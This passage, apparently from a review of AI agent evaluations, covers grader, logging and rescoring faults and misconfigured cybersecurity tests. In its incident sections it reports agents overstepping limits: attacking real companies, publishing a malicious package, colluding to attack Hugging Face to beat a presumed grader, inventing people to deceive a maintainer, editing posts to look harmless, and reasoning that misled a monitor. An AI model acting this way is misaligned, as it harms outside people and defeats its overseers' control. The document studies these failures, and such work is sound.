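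"Exactly when" is too strong if the principle is used to judge whether a fault does damage. AgentDojo doesn't disclose that its car rentals lack an end time, but this is harmless as long as no task uses the tool. A fault can also make a safety test useless even when it is disclosed to the agent. If tau2-bench simply deleted the requirement for an active line from the description, the tool would match its description but still not stop an agent from billing a suspended customer. The principle is best for deciding what needs repair, while the three levels are better for deciding whether to distrust a score.

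The principle covers only the agent, but people who read the scores need disclosure too. For example, *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that call tools, warns readers that some of its tools record an attempted operation without checking the target. Its total of 1,602 deleted files may therefore include attempts to delete files that never existed. The total would then be a poor measure of damage, though it could still be a fair measure of what the models tried to do.

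Bellibatlu and colleagues sent their findings and suggested fixes to the developers of MedAgentBench, tau2-bench and AgentDojo on 12 September 2026, and reported the remaining AgentDojo faults on 24 September. MM-ToolSandbox doesn't accept outside reports. The paper mentions no reply from the three teams, and it is unclear whether any has responded since.

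## Graders, logs and leaderboards that miscount

After an agent stops, a grader scores its run, a logger records it, and an archive stores it. A newer grader may score it again months later. An error in any of these programs can change the result even if the simulator and tools worked perfectly.

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found such errors in two public leaderboards using only their published records. The two are tau2-bench's leaderboard and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), whose developers at Princeton University and elsewhere built a shared harness partly to avoid common implementation bugs. Both leaderboards mainly measure ability, but safety evaluations rely on similar graders and logs.

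### Episodes that the grader skipped

HAL uses the airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. Nine models attempted the tasks in both Tool-Calling, a scaffold specific to the benchmark, and Generalist, HAL's general-purpose scaffold. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist's published success rate was 30%, 13 percentage points below Tool-Calling's, and it was lower with eight of the nine models. A reader could easily conclude that a general-purpose scaffold makes agents worse at specialised work.

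The gap came from how the episodes ended. τ-bench's grader runs only when an episode formally ends, either because the agent transfers the customer to a human or because the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist works through the task in its own loop, sends the customer one closing message and exits. The customer usually doesn't answer that message with the stop signal, so the episode stays open unless Generalist has already transferred the customer. The harness gives an open episode a reward of 0, the same reward as a failure. The grader scored 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of Generalist's.

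Liu replayed the agent's actions from the ungraded episodes and applied the benchmark's usual rule. Generalist's success rate rose to 0.43, level with Tool-Calling's, which changed by at most 2.5 points for any model. Among the 27 runs of the two scaffolds, 48 of the 351 pairs switched order. Each model had few episodes, so the overall shift is much more reliable than any single model's result.

The tie also depends on τ-bench's rule that a read-only task passes as long as the agent doesn't change the database. Most of Generalist's gain came from these tasks. On tasks that require a change, its pass rate rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. This rise is the most convincing part of the result, because the agent made the required change itself in all 23 newly passing episodes.

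### The graded fraction

Liu recommends publishing the graded fraction, the share of runs that reached the grader, next to every score. Generalist's entry would then have read "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%". Its true rate could have been anywhere from 0.30 to 0.79 under the worst-case bounds, so nobody could have ranked it against Tool-Calling.

Dropping the ungraded runs would have been just as misleading. About 59% of Generalist's graded runs passed (0.30/0.51), compared with about 27% of the ungraded ones once they were graded (0.13/0.49). A leaderboard that used only the graded runs would have put Generalist well ahead of Tool-Calling. Readers can see from the graded fraction that runs are missing, but they can't tell how much those runs would change the results until someone grades them.

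In a safety evaluation, the same fault could make an agent look better instead of worse. If the harness stored every ungraded run as safe, an agent that was unsafe in 20% of its runs would score 19.6% with 98% of them graded, and 10.2% with 51% graded. (This assumes that unsafe behaviour is equally common in graded and ungraded runs.)

Few projects publish the numbers needed to notice a miscount. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters and Liu (2026) examined 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents and found that none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs alongside its headline scores. When they re-scored saved outputs, changing only the reporting rule moved scores by as much as 20.9 percentage points.

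Some recent safety work handles inconclusive runs better. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) excludes runs without a clear verdict from its unsafe rate and tracks how many runs could be judged in each benchmark and condition. *SABER*, a 2026 safety benchmark for coding agents (unrelated to the project of the same name that corrected τ-bench's tasks), has a separate category for runs in which the agent was incapable of doing the task, which make up 12.5% of the total. Counting them as safe would raise the safe share from 22.9% to 35.4%.

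When a run times out, Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, still grades whatever state the agent left behind. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that 11.8% of these timed-out runs pass. Its analysis excludes infrastructure failures, which account for roughly 27% of the original trials. Excluding them is reasonable for studying why agents fail, but the share is large enough that readers need to know about it.

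### Passing by doing nothing

A grader can also run without failing and still reward the wrong behaviour. Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and decline. The grader passes these runs if the database is unchanged at the end, even if the agent did nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

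This is a specification error, since the code applies the rule correctly. It matters for safety because the impossible tasks, like a safety test, check whether an agent refuses what the airline's policy forbids. A silent agent would get a perfect score for compliance. HAL's page on *τ-bench (airline, original)* includes a "Safety" column in its table of agents. It also warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in their grading or specification, and links to a version without them.

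In their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. This check takes little effort and would have exposed τ-bench's flaw immediately. A do-nothing agent should score perfectly on a test that only counts harm, so for such tests the check is informative only alongside a measure of useful work.

They also found a fault that exaggerated a dangerous ability. In CVE-Bench, the test of attacks on known vulnerabilities, one kind of attack makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command but didn't check whether it had run. Agents could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, which inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

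### How often the verdict is wrong

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In these benchmarks, agents operate websites or desktop software. Two language models reviewed every run, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure.

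Dong and colleagues concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 runs the agent had succeeded but the grader rejected its work, and in seven the task itself was broken. WebArena's grader rejected a correct list of five book recommendations, and an OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. In both WebArena and AssistantBench, 21.7% of the sampled failure verdicts were wrong, but the researchers found no errors among 24 failures in WorkArena, which checks specific database records.

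The overall figure depends on who does the checking. On the 104 runs that all four reviewers checked, their individual estimates ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. The figure also depends on the evidence available. Without screenshots, one model found 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

The audit can't be used to correct a benchmark score, because it included no runs that had passed. If an agent fails 60% of its tasks and 10.7% of those failures are really successes, those errors lower its score by 6.4 points, but false passes could cancel that out. Similarly, a safety audit that checks only runs flagged as unsafe can find false alarms but not missed harm, which is usually the more serious error.

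In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) checked both passes and failures in four tool-use benchmarks. Three experts spent 89 hours reviewing 496 runs and disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts. The team also built its own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, and compared its verdicts with experts' in the same way.

| Benchmark | Main method of grading | Verdicts checked | Wrong |
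|---|---|---|---|
| **tau2-bench, retail** | Database comparison and text checks | 112 | 9.8% |
| **MCP-Atlas** | Language model | 89 | 13.5% |
| **BFCL v4** | Comparison of tool calls and simulator state | 200 | 20.0% |
| **LiveMCPBench** | Language model | 95 | 30.5% |
| **Tool-Veritas** | State checks, with a language model for some criteria | 420 | 4.5% |

Some of the errors resemble those in τ-bench. In one tau2-bench task, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without returning either. The run passed because the grader counted an unchanged database as correct.

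Another problem with LiveMCPBench is that its grader writes new criteria for every task each time it runs. In 23 complete runs of the same configuration, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The standard deviation of 5.4 points is a better measure of the variation, because the range tends to widen with more runs. It's unclear how much of the variation comes from the grader, since the agent also redid the tasks in each run. Grading one fixed set of agent runs repeatedly would show how much the grader contributes.

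Tool-Veritas first checks facts such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains an event. A language model then judges matters such as the quality of a reply, but it can't overrule a failed factual check. In all 19 disagreements with the experts, the benchmark was too strict, and none of its 346 passes was wrong. This is good evidence for the design, though Tool-Veritas uses its own tasks, which may be easier to grade than those of the other four.

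Strictness can still distort a ranking. The experts judged that GPT-4o-mini, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.6 had each completed 64 of the 70 tasks, but Tool-Veritas scored them at 58, 62 and 61. Strictness is the cautious choice in a test of safe behaviour, where it produces false alarms, but in a test of hacking ability it makes a model look less dangerous than it is.

Some developers have measured the errors of graders that judge safety directly. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment. An expert reviewed 50 runs that its language-model judge had flagged as violations and 50 that it had cleared. Only 36 of the flags were correct, but none of the cleared runs contained a violation. After weighting, the judge wrongly flagged 9.5% of acceptable runs of the kind sampled. By the earlier formula, with s = 1 and w = 0.095, a reported unsafe rate of 20% in such runs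 would correspond to a true rate of about 11.6%.

Other safety judges vary in how often they disagree with human annotators. The automated verdict differed from that of two human annotators in 8 of 210 runs in *LPS-Bench* (2026) and in 19 of 128 in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026). Both figures exclude runs on which the annotators disagreed with each other, which are probably the hardest to judge.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026) reports that graders miss 22% of unsafe completions when they read only the agent's final response, but 3% when they combine checks of the agent's actions with a language model's judgement. The 3% figure is probably too low, because the combined method also helped produce the reference labels.

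### One call, two charges

HAL publishes the dollar cost of each run, and Liu found that many of these figures were twice the real amount. The logging software recorded some model calls twice, once for the outer function that made the request and once for the request itself. Both entries carried the same usage figures, and HAL added them together. Of the 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly doubled totals and 46 had correct ones.

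HAL's leaderboard for *TAU-bench Airline* lists Claude Opus 4.1, at its high reasoning setting, at $149.98, but the run cost $74.99. Either price would be believable for 50 tasks. The error distorted cost comparisons between agents because it depended on the scaffold and the model's provider, rather than doubling every figure. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, all ten runs in one scaffold had correct totals, while most runs in the other two were listed at about twice their true cost.

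Other logging software can have the same problem. Braintrust's support note *nested llm call counting discrepancy* describes how nested log entries from the PydanticAI library inflate the count of model calls.

The same mistake could occur in safety evaluations that count unsafe events. Suppose a simulator and the code around it each logged every collision, and a program added the two counts. A robot with a true cost of 13 would be recorded at 26 and fail the usual limit of 25. Another robot, whose collisions were logged by only one of the two, could have a true cost of 24 and pass.

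### Actions that the agent never took

τ-bench's grader determines what the database should look like after a task by resetting it and carrying out the reference solution. The grader does this through the same function the agent uses, which adds every action to a list. HAL stored this list as the agent's actions. Liu compared the stored lists with the tool calls in the models' raw output and found the grader's actions in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the list contained the complete reference solution.

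The grader's actions usually come at the end of the list, but cutting off the end doesn't always remove them. When Generalist transferred a customer to a human, the grader ran immediately and the harness then added Generalist's closing message, which left the grader's actions in the middle of the list. Liu's first analysis missed 73 such episodes and had to be corrected.

Replaying the stored action lists confirms the problem. Among records whose reference solution has at least two relevant actions, replaying the list as stored reproduces the recorded reward 70% of the time. Removing the grader's actions before replaying raises this to 92%.

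This fault is especially worrying for safety because researchers search such records for misconduct. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, list known cases of airline agents refunding or charging customers more than double the correct amount, and note that a few confirmed incidents may be enough for a safety finding. In the stored lists, an agent that had correctly paid a customer once could appear to have paid twice, and one that had done nothing could appear to have cancelled a booking without asking.

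The fault could also hide misconduct. Suppose a safety rule requires the agent to look up a booking before changing it. An agent that skipped this step could pass a simple check for the lookup, because the grader's own lookup would be in the list. Liu doesn't report any study that reached a false conclusion because of either error. Researchers can avoid both errors by searching the models' raw output, and Liu recommends labelling each action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's.

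### Grading old runs again

When developers improve a grader, they can use it to rescore saved runs instead of paying to repeat them. Liu tested this with tau2-bench and found three outcomes.

| Tasks | What changed | What users were told | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Banking** | Corrected grading code | Old and new scores are not comparable | One model rose from ninth to joint fifth |
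| **Airline** | New criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | The changes, but not that they affect comparability | 77 of 800 verdicts flipped, and scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points |
| **Telecom** | Replay left out some tools | Warnings about individual calls, but no error | Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking change was a correct and well-documented fix, but it reversed the order of four of the 136 pairs among the leaderboard's 17 entries. Re-grading only some entries would therefore mean comparing agents by different standards.

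The telecom result came from a bug in the re-grading program. In tau2-bench's solo mode, an agent works without a simulated customer, and the saved run includes calls to tools that normally belong to the customer. The program identified this mode by checking for one agent name. Four files used a closely related name, so the program rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Each call to them returned a "not found" message, but the program continued and graded a state that those calls had never changed. One score fell from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which is strong evidence that the name check caused the drop.

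In a safety evaluation, this bug could lead a grader that inspects the final state to record a harmful run as safe. If an agent had deleted a customer's data and the replay could not find the deletion tool, the data would still be there at the end. Liu suggests that re-grading stop with an error when too many replayed calls return something different from the original, and that developers publish the verdicts that changed.

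### How the maintainers responded

Liu reported the three HAL faults on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and that the leaderboard now carried notices. The notices warn that some costs are too high by varying amounts, and that Generalist's airline scores are lower bounds that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's. They also tell users to remove the reference actions before treating a record as the agent's behaviour.

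HAL's developers responded quickly and openly, and Liu could not have found the faults if they had not published their records. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an earlier correction, in which the developers searched their logs, found that a third airline scaffold's examples contained test tasks, and excluded that scaffold's results.

This time, however, HAL had not recalculated the incorrect costs or changed the archived records by 3 November. The tau2-bench maintainers had not replied to Liu's report by then either, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom bug was still waiting for approval.

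Notices on a website also don't appear in copies of the data that people have already downloaded. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), for example, analyses 29,923 HAL runs, including the airline tasks. Any analysis that uses the stored airline scores will count Generalist's ungraded successes as failures, although the paper's conclusions could still be correct. Liu proposes putting a machine-readable list of known errors inside each archive, so that anyone who downloads the data also gets the corrections.

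## Safety tests that were wrongly connected or set up

The faults described so far could mislead readers, but they did no direct harm outside the evaluation. A collision that a simulator failed to count, for example, hurt nobody. In 2026, agents in several cybersecurity tests attacked real organisations, partly because the people running the tests had set them up wrongly. Such incidents are easier to notice than a wrong score but harder to interpret as evidence about the agents.

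Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises like those in Cybench. Evaluators usually switch off the safeguards that stop a model from hacking, to find out what it can do. The agent is therefore supposed to attack a computer, but problems arise if it attacks the wrong one.

### Claude on the real internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during these evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth incident.

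The prompts described the environments as simulations with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environments, all built by one outside partner, connected to the internet. This is an implementation bug because the environments didn't match the description given to Claude. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

| Model | Further problem | What the model did | How it ended |
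|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs)** | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Entered the company's system, downloaded user data and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account | It lost access |
| **Claude Mythos 5** | The intended solution is unclear | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and entered a security firm's database | The session timed out |
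| **Internal research model** | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| **Early version of Claude Opus 4.6** | The command for giving up didn't work | Entered an outsider's machine and read one person's details | It used up its budget |

The July review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and identified six in which it had entered real systems. The fourth incident came from a set of runs that the review had missed. The total probably includes many runs in which Claude never found the connection or never ran out of permitted things to try, so six in 141,006 is less reassuring than it sounds. A more useful figure would be how often a model attacks an outside system once it has found one and is stuck.

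### Mistake or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that Claude had been doing its assigned task under a false belief that the evaluators had given it. Cybersecurity exercises often include realistic details, so such details are not clear evidence that a target is real. Some outside commentators also emphasized the evaluators' role. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, had called an earlier incident at OpenAI "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and saw the same lessons in Anthropic's. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* stresses that neither company's models would have done this without prompting.

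By September, Anthropic had changed its view, and it now describes two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, where a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, where it keeps going with the task even though this could cause harm. Anthropic also regrets drawing strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said it believed.

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic showed the tool outputs from its run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly labelled evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. But the gap probably overstates the bias, because the fresh copies had not read the false statement about internet access.

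How far that statement excuses the agent depends on whether the clues are independent. Suppose the statement makes a sensible agent 99% sure that it is in a simulation. Three independent clues, each ten times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation, should then make it 91% sure that it is on the real internet. But the clues may not be independent, since designers who fake one detail convincingly will probably fake others too. An agent could reasonably keep believing it is in a simulation for longer than this calculation suggests, though hardly for a whole run of more than 1,800 actions.

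A second experiment is stronger evidence of misalignment. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, then re-ran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. The model said its target might be real in about 88% of re-runs with the added signs, up from about 11% without them. Yet it acted outside the test area in about 45% of re-runs in both cases. If a false belief were the whole explanation, the model should have held back more often once it said it had doubts.

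The investigators also questioned the model directly. When it admitted some chance of real harm, they asked why it was continuing. It stopped or scaled back in only 7% of those cases, and in 56% it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Adding a record showing that the business was long established barely changed how often the model went on to interact with the company's site (69% before, 67% after). A notice on the site prohibiting access cut this rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interactions involved reading without changing anything. A firm instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero. So Opus 4.7 respected prohibitions it saw, but it almost never considered whether it had permission.

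The internal research model looked best in July because it stopped by itself. Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that more advanced models might respond better. But when the investigators re-ran it from that same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further block of ten actions gave it another 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its choices were strongly linked, it might have carried on indefinitely. The one run in which it stopped is therefore very weak evidence that the model has a good disposition.

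### Agents that knew the rules

Anthropic began its review because of an incident at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit one specified vulnerability in a program. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated at OpenAI for six days and reported their findings in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

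The agents mostly wanted to know how the benchmark would score them. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, and they hoped to find information about this grader at Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the grader, and for about 60% it was the main motive. About 30% were mainly looking for task solutions or records of other agents' runs. (A language model did this sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it closely.)

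As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using that kind of grader. The agents could have gotten perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack was mainly meant to get past a check that did not exist.

OpenAI's mistakes contributed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. OpenAI also had a warning in late June, when agents gained administrator access to the internal software store through which they later communicated. It paused some evaluations, replaced the store with a fresh copy and approved a restart on 7 July, but agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

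Even so, a false belief doesn't excuse the agents here. Under their instructions, only the specified vulnerability counted, and many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, over 90% took part. A few held back, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering.

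That 90% covers only agents that had already found the board, where hundreds of others were urging them on, so it does not estimate how often such a model would attack a company. Some of the models' training had also rewarded collaboration with other agents, according to one OpenAI researcher, which might explain why they followed requests so readily.

Wijk and colleagues had no access to the main model involved, so they couldn't re-run it with solvable tasks or without the message board. The agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, although The Decoder reported that METR considers this one of the questions an incident investigation should answer. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model.

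Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the incident, again with a task that no agent could complete honestly. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit scoring loopholes attacked it in 38% of runs. An impossible task alone is therefore not enough to produce the attack, at least in Claude models.

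### Internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s August findings come from a test that intentionally gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

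Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models took none in their 44 runs. All the models faced broadly the same challenge, which suggests a real difference between them. However, the runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left online.

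In a number of runs of this test, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards transgression, but the agent behaved the same way in some runs with the correct instructions, so the error was not necessary for the behaviour. It may still have made the behaviour much more common, and comparing the rates under the two prompts would show by how much.

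Accounts of the rules also differ. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, OpenAI said that its agents had violated rules on internet access. AISI says it had not specifically told agents to stay off the open internet or avoid social engineering, because it had been unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions. Agents can't break rules they weren't given, but a well-behaved agent should not need a rule against inventing people to deceive a stranger. The agent that did this also edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone challenged it.

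### Separating the agent from its circumstances

A harm can require both a faulty test and a badly behaved agent. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly isolated, and that more alignment training would probably have made Mythos 5 less prone to such behaviour. The evaluators are responsible for the open connection whatever the agent was like, but knowing this doesn't help predict how the agent will behave on its next task.

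The instructions are a good place to start when judging what a test shows about an agent. Breaking a clear rule reveals more about an agent than acting on false information does, so the evidence against OpenAI's agents is stronger in this respect than the evidence against Claude. What the agent could observe also matters, but only in combination with what the evaluators had told it.

An agent's written reasoning is most convincing when it counts against the agent. OpenAI's agents had little reason to write that the attack was out of scope unless they thought so. Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation are less reliable, because they justified what it was already doing. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to investigators, but in 27% when they described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Its reasoning also misled one of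 Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the reasoning was included and about 50% when it was removed.

Re-running the test with the error fixed gives the best evidence, but more than one thing can count as the error. For example, closing the internet connection would have prevented the harm but revealed nothing about the agent. Mythos 5 would probably have tried to publish its package anyway and failed, and the log would have looked like an ordinary unsuccessful run.

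When Anthropic corrected the false statement by adding a line stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with the original upload, but in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

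Letting the agent quit tests whether being unable to quit caused the incident. When revised instructions let the internal research model end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every re-run within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times in its original run, so a working way to quit might well have prevented that incident too.

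These results support the evaluator-error explanation more strongly than Anthropic's September verdict suggests, because correct information or a usable exit removed most of the harmful behaviour. Evaluator error isn't the whole explanation, though, because Mythos 5 went ahead when it had strong but inconclusive evidence that it could harm real people, and stopped reliably only when the evidence was beyond doubt. That is worse than an honest mistake, but much less serious than a willingness to attack targets it accepts are real. This behaviour also matters outside tests, since agents in ordinary use will sometimes have wrong information and tasks they can't complete.

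Re-running different models from the same point is another way to separate a model's disposition from its circumstances. From the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of re-runs, while Claude Opus 5 held back in all of them. From the point where the internal research model had turned on its neighbours, Mythos 5 held back in about 38% of re-runs and Opus 5 almost never did, so neither was consistently more cautious than the other.

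All these re-runs begin partway through a transcript, so a model may just be continuing what it appears to have started. Anthropic therefore also built complete simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had said, correctly this time, that at least part of the situation was fake. Repeating the original test with a live connection would avoid this problem, but nobody could do so safely.

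### A head start on the hardest network

A set-up error is easier to assess when a test measures only ability, because the evaluators want the agent to break in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The missing run hardly matters, because counting it as a failure would still give GPT-6 Astra a 92% success rate.

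The set-up error matters more than the small number of runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the error gave the model extra access, and that the network had no security team watching it. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies a success rate of at least about 73% on the network as it was set up, with 95% confidence. More runs would narrow that range, but they couldn't show how the model would do without the extra access, because it would have that access in every run.

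The result is still evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can get through a hardened network without human help once it has that access. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures show that the access alone was not enough and that the newer models are much more capable. An attacker with a similar foothold in a real company might benefit from that ability, although real defenders could interrupt the attack.

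The result does not show that the model could compromise the network from the starting point AISI intended. Rerunning the test on GPT-6.2 Astra with the access corrected would settle this. Unlike a repeat of the Claude incidents, a rerun would put no outsiders at risk, provided the network really is isolated.

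## Metamorphic testing of environments

A simulator error that records too low a cost may never be noticed, whereas an agent that breaks into a real company eventually will be. Metamorphic relations can expose such an error because they compare two runs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct cost of either.

Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, define a metamorphic relation for a program P as a rule about any two inputs x and y:

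if r_in(x, y) holds, then r_out(P(x), P(y)) must hold

Here r_in describes how the inputs are related, and r_out describes how the outputs must be related. The tester runs the program on x, changes x in the way r_in describes to get y, and runs the program on y. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that adds two numbers, where swapping the numbers must not change the result. If the result changes, the program is wrong. Satisfying the relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, since a program that multiplied the numbers by mistake would also pass.

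Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, introduced the method as a way to build new tests from tests that had revealed no error. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, checking that a route really is the shortest is impractical. But the shortest route back must be equally long, and if the route passes through a third point, the shortest distances to and from that point must add up to the total. In their example, running the program on the reverse route and the two part-routes reveals an error. The rule about the reverse route doesn't apply if some links are one-way, so even a simple relation depends on assumptions about the problem.

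### Relations for safety costs

Both ideas carry over to environments that count unsafe events. If a tester mirrors a map and the robot's moves, the total cost should stay the same. If the tester stops an episode partway and starts a second one from the state it had reached, the two costs should add up to the cost of the uninterrupted episode. In a third kind of relation, changing something that is supposed to matter, such as a wet tile or a tool's argument, must change the cost or the state.

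Mirroring is only a valid test if the environment is meant to be symmetric. *Reflex* (2026), a method that uses symmetry to speed up training, requires that reflection leave the reward and physics unchanged. Its developers checked this by hand for each task. The same check can find bugs, though they weren't using it for that. The walking robot whose feet had unequal friction would probably have failed it, because swapping the commands and starting positions of its legs would have changed how it walked.

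Developers already routinely check that the same random seed gives the same result, which is a very simple metamorphic relation. PettingZoo's seed test, described in Farama Foundation's *Testing Environments*, compares two separate copies of an environment, then checks that a single copy repeats itself after a reset. The second check can reveal data left over from the previous episode, such as the uncleared queues and packet counters that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists among common simulator bugs. The length of the test matters because some environments fail it only long after the start.

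A relation that requires equal results can't detect an output that never changes. The contact forces in Ant, which were stuck at zero, would have passed a mirror test, a split test and a seed test. Dropping the ant from two different heights and requiring different forces would have exposed the fault. If Safety-Gymnasium did produce the same layout for every seed, as one user reported, it would pass the seed test, so the tester would also need to require that different seeds usually give different layouts.

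Errors that scale every cost equally are hard to catch with metamorphic tests. If a logger counts every collision twice, a mirrored episode still costs the same as the original, and the costs of a split episode's parts still add up to the total. To catch this error, the relation has to specify the size of the change, for instance that one extra collision must add exactly 1 to the cost.

### Testing the grid

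The upper route in the 5×5 grid has a correct cost of 3. Each table cell below gives the cost the code records for the original run, followed by the cost it records after the change. Bold marks the results that break the relation.

| Change | Correct code | Fault A (rows and columns swapped) | Fault B (last step omitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror left to right** | 3, then 3 | **1, then 2** | 2, then 2 |
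| **Transpose the grid** | 3, then 3 | 1, then 1 | 2, then 2 |
| **Split after the third step** | 3, then 2 + 1 | 1, then 0 + 1 | **2, then 1 + 0** |
| **Dry the first wet tile** | 3, then 2 | **1, then 1** | 2, then 1 |
| **Dry the goal** | 3, then 2 | 1, then 0 | **2, then 2** |

Mirroring exposes Fault A because it moves the wet tiles in row 1 to columns 2 and 3. The faulty code then penalizes the robot in rows 2 and 3 of column 1, which the mirrored route crosses on its way down. Transposing the grid, so that rows become columns, can never expose this fault, because the fault is itself a swap of rows and columns and has the same effect on both runs. A tester who chose this symmetry would conclude that the code for wet tiles worked.

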